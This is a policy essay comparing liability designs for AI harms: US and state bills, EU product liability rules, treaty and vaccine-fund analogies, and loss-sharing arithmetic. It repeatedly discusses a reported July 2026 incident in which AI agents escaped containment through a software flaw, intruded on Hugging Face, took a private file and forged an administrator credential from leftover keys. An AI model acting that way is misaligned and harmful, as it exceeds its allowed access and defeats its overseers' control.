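The senators most likely announced this bill on 29 September but had not filed it by 1 October, though reports conflict. On 1 October, Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it, while Roll Call called it upcoming legislation. On 2 October, LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, still referred to plans to introduce it.

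Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is the only one of the congressional drafts that is strict in the full sense. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. Third parties have the best claim to strict liability because they never chose the risk. If the final text has no minimum level of harm, a company in Hugging Face's position could recover its losses without finding out what the developer's managers knew. Trahan released the text on 7 October as a discussion draft, for comment before formal introduction.

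Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, recommended at Hawley's hearing on 30 September that developers and deployers be strictly liable only when an AI-related cyber incident kills or seriously injures someone, LaCasse reports. For damages and losses from agents' cyberattacks more generally, he suggested a new right to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Like the traditional doctrine, his proposal reserves strict liability for physical harm. Hugging Face would have to sue under the amended Act, and its chances of winning would depend on what Congress substituted for the Act's intent requirement.

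State proposals differ just as much. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Forkast links to several crimes in Florida and the Hugging Face breach, would make companies liable for failing to address known loopholes in their systems. A company that had never looked for loopholes might owe nothing, so the rule could discourage testing. Rhode Island's S 358, a 2025 bill that did not pass that year, came closer to strict liability. It would have made developers of large models pay for injuries to non-users even if the developers had been careful.

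### What the administration and the companies want

The Trump administration supports holding AI developers liable, though it dislikes most new liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Existing law does not reliably make them liable. Stanciuc also reports Gabriel Weil's warning that, under current law, nobody might be liable when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

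On 9 October the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, issued a press statement telling companies to disclose incidents immediately and to "remedy any and all harm", according to Eastland. Taken literally, that duty is broader than any bill in Congress would impose. But the task force did not specify the consequences it threatened, and victims cannot enforce the statement in court.

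The administration's National AI Legislative Framework, from March 2026, would instead limit developers' liability. According to The Fulcrum, its main recommendations are that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, that Congress should avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits, and that a single national standard should override most state rules on AI. By following the framework, Congress could therefore prevent any state from adopting the ARCH Act, at least for misuse. Bessent's statement and the framework are compatible only if developers are liable for what their models do by themselves and not for what criminals do with them. Neither the administration nor Congress has written that distinction into law.

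Some proposals that companies favour would reduce their liability further. In April 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would exempt developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. The exemption would apply if developers had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would make it hardest to sue after the largest disasters, whereas the ARCH Act, with almost the same thresholds, makes it easiest. Anthropic opposed the Illinois bill.

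Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower immunity in 2025. It would protect developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their tools, unless the developer had acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct, NBC News reported. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work. Haykel calls immunity in exchange for audits and openness a "carrot". The exchange can produce useful information, but a patient injured by a model's bad advice could then sue only the doctor, who knows much less than the developer about why the model failed.

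Hawley also accused the AI companies of seeking an exemption from antitrust law. Such an exemption would let competitors cooperate, perhaps on safety or a mutual insurer, but it would not change what they owe victims.

### The European Union's change of course

In October 2020 the European Parliament voted 626 to 25 for a draft regulation under which operators of high-risk AI systems would be liable for harm regardless of fault. The draft counted as operators both the person who used the system and benefited from it and any company that supplied its data and technical support and kept some control. Operators could not plead that they had been careful or that the AI had acted autonomously, but they could plead force majeure, an event beyond anyone's control. They would also be required to carry insurance.

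The caps were very low. Victims of one accident could receive at most €2 million in total for deaths and injuries, and €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses. If claims exceeded a cap, each victim's payment would shrink in proportion. If an accident killed 100 people, enough to trigger the ARCH Act, their families would have received an average of €20,000 each. Parliament wrote the scheme two years before ChatGPT appeared, and it might have suited an accident with a drone or a delivery robot.

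Parliament cannot formally propose EU laws, but the European Commission can, and it chose a fault rule instead. The AI Liability Directive it proposed in September 2022 would have kept each country's own fault requirement but made cases easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused what the AI did. The Commission would have reconsidered strict liability and compulsory insurance five years after the rules took effect.

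In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. In a July 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, Andrea Bertolini argued that the fault-based draft had been a mistake and that high-risk systems should be subject to strict liability.

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in October 2024. It applies from 9 December 2026, and products already on the market by then stay under the old directive of 1985. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or on the maker's servers. Victims don't have to prove carelessness. The new directive has no cap on liability, whereas the old one let countries cap a producer's liability for identical items at €70 million or more.

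Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, except property used only for work. It also covers the loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. If an AI agent wipes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of recovering them, but a company whose customer records are wiped cannot claim because the directive compensates only individuals. A European firm in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law, as would anyone harmed by a model that its developer had tested but never supplied to anyone.

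When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, which will matter for American and Chinese models. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if its supplier is not acting commercially. A company that publishes weights to attract paying customers may find it hard to claim the exemption.

The directive also keeps some of the withdrawn proposal's measures to make proof easier for claimants. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a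 defect is likely.

### Harm without a defect

All this makes a defect easier to prove, but liability still requires one. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test concerns the product, so even a very careful manufacturer can be liable. But if a product passes the test and still hurts someone, the manufacturer is not liable under these rules.

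Suppose a medical model gives seriously harmful advice to 100 patients in every 10,000, while doctors working alone would have harmed 200. The developer publishes the error rate, and nobody knows how to reduce it. A court could well decide that people are not entitled to expect anything safer, and that the model is therefore not defective. The 100 patients would then get nothing under the directive. If the law imposed strict liability for running the model, the developer would have to compensate all 100, because the court would decide only whether the model caused the harm and how much the harm cost.

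Misuse raises a similar difficulty. If a criminal asks a model to find a weakness in a bank's software and it does so accurately, the model has worked. The victim would have to argue that people were entitled to expect a refusal. That is plausible if the request was plainly criminal, but much less so if it looked like ordinary security work. (Once there is a defect, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming a third party who exploited it.)

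Even when a claimant proves a defect, the manufacturer is not liable if the most advanced scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product would not have revealed the defect. Developers may plead this defence when a model behaves in a way nobody foresaw. Claimants can reply that unpredictable behaviour is a well-known danger of these models. No court has yet decided how specific the knowledge must be. Member states may remove the defence, within limits, and a few did so under the old directive.

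The directive does not stop member states from imposing liability on grounds other than a defect, so a country could add strict liability for training or running frontier models. In countries without it, a person injured by a non-defective model must prove fault under national law, without the help that the withdrawn directive would have given.

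## Which features fit harms from advanced AI

The table compares the older regimes with two liability designs for AI: Trout's, which is capped and insured, and the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act. The tort column shows American law on abnormally dangerous activities.

| | Space treaty | Oil conventions | Nuclear treaties | Tort | Trout's scheme | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liable party | Launching states | Shipowner | Plant operator | Whoever carries on the activity | Developer | Every frontier developer behind the model |
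| Main defences | Claimant's intent or gross negligence | War, natural disaster, sabotage | War, insurrection | Victim's own conduct | Claimant's own wrongdoing | None listed |
| Damage covered | Injury, property | Clean-up, property, lost income, restoration | Injury, property, some financial loss | Injury, property | Catastrophes and near misses | Catastrophes only |
| Cap | None | Rises with ship size | Usual | None | Yes | None |
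| Compulsory cover | Left to each state | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | None |
| Backstop | None | Oil importers' funds | Public money in many countries | None | Government, for uninsurable risks | None |
| Where claims go | Diplomacy, then a commission | Courts where the damage occurred | Courts where the accident happened | Ordinary courts | Not specified | Any competent court |

The three treaty regimes differ on caps, on insurance and on whether a company or a government pays. In all three, people can usually tell before an accident who would pay for it, because states register satellites and ships and license reactors. The accidents also leave physical evidence, such as markings on wreckage or oil that chemists can match to a cargo. But an intrusion by one company's AI agent may look the same as one by another company's agent or by a person. Cause will therefore probably be harder to prove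 for AI than for the older hazards, and strict liability still requires that proof.

### A trigger that someone can measure

The trigger for no-fault liability can be set too high, as it was in nuclear law. The Three Mile Island accident disrupted thousands of lives but released too little radiation to count as "extraordinary", which the trigger required. The oil spill conventions set no minimum spill size, so a tanker's owner owes compensation even when a spill fouls only a jetty.

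The oil approach suits AI better, as long as people can observe the covered event. Deaths and financial losses are easy to count, but only after someone has shown that an AI system caused them. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported also uses a test based on the type of event rather than the amount of damage. Its list of critical harms includes the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

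For rogue agents, a similar test might be whether a model entered a computer system without the owner's permission. Investigators could often establish that from records, without first valuing the loss. This low threshold would bring in many small claims, but the oil funds dealt with nearly 39,000 claims from one small tanker, which suggests that administrators could cope.

### One party to pay first

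Channelling liability to one party suits nuclear power because one company runs the plant. With AI, the developer trains the model, the deployer decides what it can access, and the user gives it instructions. Tran thinks choosing where to channel liability in such a fragmented industry is arguably "bordering on the practically infeasible". Many deployers are small firms that could not bear a large loss. Channelling can also protect other people whose negligence contributed to the accident, a moral objection that Germany and Austria raised when governments drafted the Paris Convention.

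An AI developer might compare itself to a company that makes a part that isn't defective. Ramakrishnan cites *O'Neil v Crane* (2012), in which California's Supreme Court refused to hold such a company liable for another company's dangerous product. The court doubted that anyone could insure against the unknown hazards of every product that might use the part. The argument has some force for general-purpose models, but a hospital can't inspect a model the way an engineer can inspect a valve.

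The oil conventions offer a better compromise than nuclear law because the shipowner pays the victims and can then recover from whoever was to blame. A developer could likewise pay first and recover from a deployer that had removed a safeguard or given an agent access against the developer's warnings, so deployers would still have a reason to be careful.

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act extends liability further, to the developer of any base model from which the harmful model was derived, even by distillation (training a new model on an older one's outputs). Read literally, the Act could make a developer liable for the whole loss even if a rival distilled its model without permission. The developer's best defense would be that its contribution was too remote to count as a legal cause.

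### Deliberate misuse

Under the nuclear treaties, operators must pay even if terrorists cause the accident. A tanker's owner owes nothing if a saboteur was entirely to blame, but the importers' fund still compensates victims. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw a third rule from nuclear practice, that operators are liable for what third parties do if security was inadequate. They want AI companies to remain responsible for misuse on similar grounds. That test is close to negligence and milder than the treaties' rule on terrorism.

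The strict nuclear rule would suit the theft of model weights. Ramakrishnan points out that developers can enable misuse by failing to protect their weights from insiders, outside attackers and hostile states. A developer can choose where to store unreleased weights and who can access them, much as a nuclear operator controls a site. If a thief uses the weights to attack a hospital, it is reasonable to make the developer pay without asking whether its security met some standard. But the war exclusion would need careful drafting, because the thief might work for a foreign government. Oman's dispute over the *Caroline Bezengi* shows how much can depend on the wording of such an exclusion.

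Customer misuse needs a different rule, because developers who had to pay for all of it would refuse too many harmless requests, such as Ramakrishnan's example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine. The oil approach works better here. A fund financed by a levy could pay victims, and the developer would owe damages only if its safeguards were inadequate. The levy would not depend on how the model answered a particular question, so it would not push the developer towards refusing.

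### Weights that nobody can recall

The space treaty assigns liability at launch. This rule works for published weights only where investigators can identify the model. Strict liability can therefore still reward a developer for releasing a model that victims cannot trace, as Ramakrishnan objects.

A charge at the time of release would deal with this objection. A regulator could estimate the danger from a set of weights and require the developer to pay into a fund before publishing them, much as American regulators set the insurance for each rocket launch. The developer would pay whether or not anyone later traced an attack to its model, so it would gain less from making the model hard to trace.

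The charge would also discourage some useful releases. Open weights let outsiders do safety research and can reduce the power of a few large companies, but the publisher may earn nothing from either benefit. The regulator could exempt models that add little danger beyond that of models already available. It could also lower the charge for staged release, in which a developer gives access to selected groups before the public. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted early access to powerful models in this way. Staging gives outsiders time to find dangers and defenders time to repair their systems while the developer can still decide against a public release.

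An insurer would also want to know when its exposure ended. The ARCH Act's special rule covers harm within five years of release, but victims have six years to sue after they discover, or should have discovered, the injury. Someone who was harmed in the fifth year and noticed at once could therefore sue as late as the eleventh year after release. That is long for software but shorter than the 30 years the amended Paris Convention allows for radiation injuries.

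### Losses that are not physical

The most important feature of the older law to carry over to AI is the oil conventions' coverage of lost income and response costs, because investigation, repair and lost business are likely to be the main costs of many computer intrusions.

Those categories would not cover every harm. The theft of medical records can hurt people who lose no money, and a court would struggle to put a value on the loss of privacy. A fund could pay a fixed sum to each person affected, which would be crude but avoid thousands of disputes over how much each person lost. Tran also describes slow, diffuse harms such as algorithmic bias and the erosion of reliable information. No older regime handles these well, because there is no single accident and often no identifiable group of victims. Regulation is probably a better response than compensation.

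### Claims across borders

Nuclear treaties send all claims to the courts of one country, which makes sense when the accident happens at one plant. One court can divide limited money fairly, but distant victims have to sue in that country. Tran recalls that there was a gap even between treaty members until the late 1980s, because an accident in a Paris Convention country did not automatically create liability for damage in a Vienna Convention country.

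An escaped model might do damage in 50 countries at once. Under the oil-spill rule, victims can sue where the damage occurred and collect from the tanker's compulsory insurance. A similar rule would help with AI only if developers had to keep insurance or other funds that foreign victims could reach. Otherwise, a victim who won a case in Kenya might then have to enforce the judgment in California.

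The ARCH Act might let that victim sue in America instead, since the Act applies whenever the model was available in the state that passed it. But American judges can dismiss a case they think belongs in a foreign court, as a New York judge did with the Bhopal claims in 1986.

A fund could spare victims both problems. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the international vaccine-sharing programme Covax set up no-fault compensation that also reached people in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. Financing an AI fund through a levy on developers would resolve most of Tran's doubts about using public money for AI, though governments would still have to agree on who runs the fund and how much each company pays.

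### Proving what the AI caused

In its summary of the ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot see, and so cannot prove, the important design and safety choices hidden inside a few labs. Under strict liability, whether the developer has to pay does not depend on those choices. But evidence of causation is often hidden in the same labs, and the Act neither requires them to disclose it nor presumes causation if they don't. A claimant still has to show that an AI system was involved, which company was behind it, and that the harm would not have happened without the system.

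Logs help most with the first two. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, by Forlini (2026), describes Hugging Face's published 23-page reconstruction of the July intrusion. A victim's own records can show in detail what an intruder did without showing who ran it, and Hugging Face learned who ran this one from OpenAI.

*How to Count AIs*, an article on liability for AI agents, distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each AI action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which sorts agents into separate, lasting entities with stable goals. Thick identification is much harder because agents can copy themselves, split and merge. The article proposes to achieve both through companies that humans own and AIs run, with the power to hold property and to sue. Compensation mostly requires only thin identification. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs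 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one internal OpenAI model found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. If a theft had followed, it would have been hard to say which agent caused it. But OpenAI ran all of them, so under a rule that makes the company liable, a court would not have to identify the agent. If the agents had belonged to two companies, a court could make both liable to the victim and let them argue about their shares.

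The weakness of logs is that the developer usually holds them. Ramakrishnan argues that evidence of causation is even more damaging to a company under strict liability than under negligence, so developers may be tempted to record less. The model is also evidence. OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the research prototype behind the July intrusion, which was sensible for security, but a claimant who wanted an expert to test it would need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order. A law could require developers to keep the logs and a copy of the model, and presume that the model caused the harm if the developer could not produce them.

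Logs are of little use when a criminal runs a downloaded model. They also cannot show what would have happened without the AI. Suppose a terrorist asks a model for help with a pathogen, reads textbooks and consults a chemist. A court could not tell from a complete record of the conversation whether the attack would have failed without the model's help. Reddy contrasts this with nuclear power, where the path from reactor failure to harm is comparatively easy to follow, and suggests that AI liability will need both transparency rules and statutory presumptions.

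Courts have created several presumptions of their own. Ramakrishnan gives these examples:

- If a manufacturer fails to give a warning, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded it.
- In *Gardner v National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had gone overboard, perhaps more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court held the shipowner liable in full.
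- In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women blamed their cancers on DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. They could not identify the manufacturer, so the court allowed them to claim from several makers according to market share.

The first two depend on the defendant having done something wrong. A judge may be less willing to ease the plaintiff's burden of proving causation when the defendant was careful, so a strict liability statute should include its own presumption of causation. Market-share liability is a poor fit for AI. DES was the same drug whoever made it, so a company's sales roughly matched its contribution to the risk. AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, so a careful company with many customers could have to pay for harm caused by a careless rival's model.

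Courts could also make a developer pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a developer's model enabled an attack that cost $100 million. Under the usual test, the developer is liable only if its model more likely than not enabled the attack, so it would pay nothing. If the chance were 60%, it would pay the full $100 million. Proportional liability would make it pay $40 million in the first case and $60 million in the second. This gives better incentives on average, but it requires courts to estimate probabilities that experts may not agree on, and it compensates every victim for only part of the loss.

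### How the vaccine scheme presumes cause

The American vaccine injury programme avoids much of this argument by deciding in advance which injuries count. It is funded by a tax on vaccines. The rate is $0.75 a dose, according to PolicyRisk, but a combined vaccine is taxed for each disease it prevents. Claimants file a petition against the government rather than the manufacturer, which the law largely protects from suits.

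The programme's Vaccine Injury Table lists conditions for each type of vaccine and how soon after vaccination they must appear. Someone who meets its requirements does not have to prove that the vaccine caused the injury. The government can defeat the claim only by proving that something else probably caused it. People with other injuries can still claim, but they have to prove cause in the ordinary way.

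HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), from the federal health agency that runs the programme, gives the following totals from 1988 to 1 August 2026.

| | |
|---|---|
| Petitions filed | 30,096 |
| Petitions decided | 26,670 |
| Found eligible for compensation | 13,310 |
| Dismissed | 13,360 |
| Paid to claimants | $5.02 billion |
| Paid to claimants' lawyers | $0.65 billion |

Claimants in the vaccine programme received an average of about $378,000, and their lawyers got about 11% of the money. American nuclear insurers spent 71% of their money on investigating and defending claims. This comparison makes the vaccine programme look somewhat better than it should, because its figures leave out the government's own costs.

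The programme has become more generous to claimants. It compensated 11,050 (74%) of the 14,970 decided petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, or about two people for every million vaccine doses distributed. Nearly three-fifths of those compensated received settlements, without a finding by the government or a court that the vaccine had caused the injury. Even so, a petition takes two to three years on average, and PolicyRisk lists a $250,000 limit on compensation for pain and suffering.

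A no-fault scheme is not necessarily generous. America also has a no-fault programme for vaccines and treatments used in emergencies such as the COVID-19 pandemic. If an injury is not on one of its few tables, the claimant needs compelling scientific evidence that the vaccine or treatment caused it. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) reports that the programme had found only 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible by June, less than 2%. Some claims were refused because medical records were missing, so the standard of proof does not explain the whole difference.

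A table would work less well for AI than for vaccines. A vaccinated person usually has a dated record of the dose, but someone harmed by AI may have no record of exposure. Doctors can also compare the health of millions of vaccinated people, whereas a new model may be out of date before anyone has good statistics on it. A table for AI would work best for narrow events that leave records. If a company lets an AI agent change its database and records vanish during the agent's session, the law could presume that the agent deleted them. It could also presume that an AI carried out an intrusion if the attacker's methods matched those of a known group of agents. A table could not cover the case of the chemist and the pathogen.

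The bigger problem is deterrence, because the vaccine tax, like other flat levies, does not reward safer makers. American regulators make up for this by examining vaccines before they go on sale, but they do not do the same for frontier models. An AI fund should therefore be able to pay the victim first and then recover the money from any developer it can identify. The levy would cover the cost only when the fund could not identify the developer or the developer could not pay.

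### The July intrusion under each design

If the United States had copied one of these designs before July 2026, changing only the words needed to apply it to AI, Hugging Face's prospects would have been roughly as follows.

| Design | Would Hugging Face recover its costs? |
|---|---|
| Space treaty | No, because both companies are American |
| Oil conventions | Probably, including investigation and repair |
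| Tort law on abnormally dangerous activities | Doubtful, because the harm was mostly to data |
| Trout's scheme | Only if the agents "easily could have" caused a catastrophe |
| ARCH Act | No, because the damage was too small |
| Vaccine-style fund | Yes, if its table listed intrusions by AI agents |

The oil model does best because it has no minimum loss and pays for the response as well as the damage. It could also have helped the other people affected, such as the user whose private file the agents took.

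The models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI did not make. Under a nuclear-style rule, OpenAI would still have to compensate Hugging Face, and the software's maker would owe nothing. Under the oil model, OpenAI would also pay Hugging Face first, but it could then try to recover some of the money from the maker. Neither rule would require Hugging Face to show intent, so its claim would not be weakened by its chief executive telling reporters that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as The Record reported.

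### A loss of $60 billion

After a catastrophe, victims' compensation would depend more on the money available than on the liability rule. Suppose an escaped model causes $60 billion of damage and its developer has $20 billion in assets. Under unlimited strict liability without insurance, victims could recover at most a third of their losses.

Now suppose the country has a pool like the one for American reactors. The developer carries $0.5 billion of insurance, and six firms, including the developer, must each contribute $2 billion after a catastrophe. The insurance and contributions together pay $12.5 billion, or 21%.

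The pool pays less, but its money is more certain. The lone developer's $20 billion may consist largely of computer chips, shares in other companies and models that nobody wants after the disaster. Secured lenders may also have a claim ahead of the victims. If the assets fetched less than $12.5 billion, the victims would have done better with the pool. They might also wait years for a bankruptcy court to divide the money. The pool could start paying within weeks if the firms had already set aside the money or obtained bank guarantees. Otherwise they might struggle to raise it, because a disaster that ruined one developer could make it hard for the others to borrow.

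A law could combine the two. The pool would pay its $12.5 billion immediately, and the responsible developer would remain liable up to the value of its remaining assets. After its $2 billion contribution to the pool, the developer would have up to $18 billion left. Victims could then receive as much as $30.5 billion, or 51% of their losses.

If the state paid the remainder, victims would be fully compensated under any of these arrangements, at a cost to taxpayers of $40 billion with the lone developer, $47.5 billion with the pool and $29.5 billion with the combination. If the state paid only $20 billion, victims would recover 67%, 54% and 84% of their losses, respectively. The state could also pay victims at once and collect from the developer later, as the American oil spill fund does, so that victims wouldn't have to wait for their money during a slow bankruptcy.

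The arrangements also affect how careful a developer would be. The table takes Ramakrishnan's illustrative safety programmes for a developer facing a possible catastrophe and applies them to this $60 billion loss. Each figure in the last three columns is the cost of the precautions plus the expected payment, in millions of dollars, excluding insurance premiums.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Owes all $60 billion | Owes $20 billion | Owes $2 billion to the pool |
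|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 1,200 | 400 | 40 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 610 | 210 | 30 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 350 | 150 | 60 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 260 | 220 | 202 |

A developer that could pay for the whole loss would choose the comprehensive programme. If it could lose only $20 billion, it would choose the advanced one, and if it could lose only its $2 billion contribution, it would choose the basic one. The six firms together could lose $12 billion, so they would collectively prefer the advanced programme. This gives them a reason to inspect each other, but they can do so only if the pool gives them that power. Under the combined arrangement, the individual developer could again lose $20 billion, so it has its own reason to choose the advanced programme.

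A state top-up would leave all these choices unchanged if the developer did not pay for it. If the state instead used the combined arrangement and charged the developer the expected cost of the state's $29.5 billion guarantee, the fee would be $147.5 million with the advanced programme and $29.5 million with the comprehensive one. The developer's total cost, including the fee, would be $297.5 million with the advanced programme and $249.5 million with the comprehensive one, so it would choose the comprehensive programme, which is safer. To set these fees, the state would have to inspect the developer's precautions and estimate how much they reduced the risk. If it charged every developer the same fee, the developer in this example would choose the advanced programme again.
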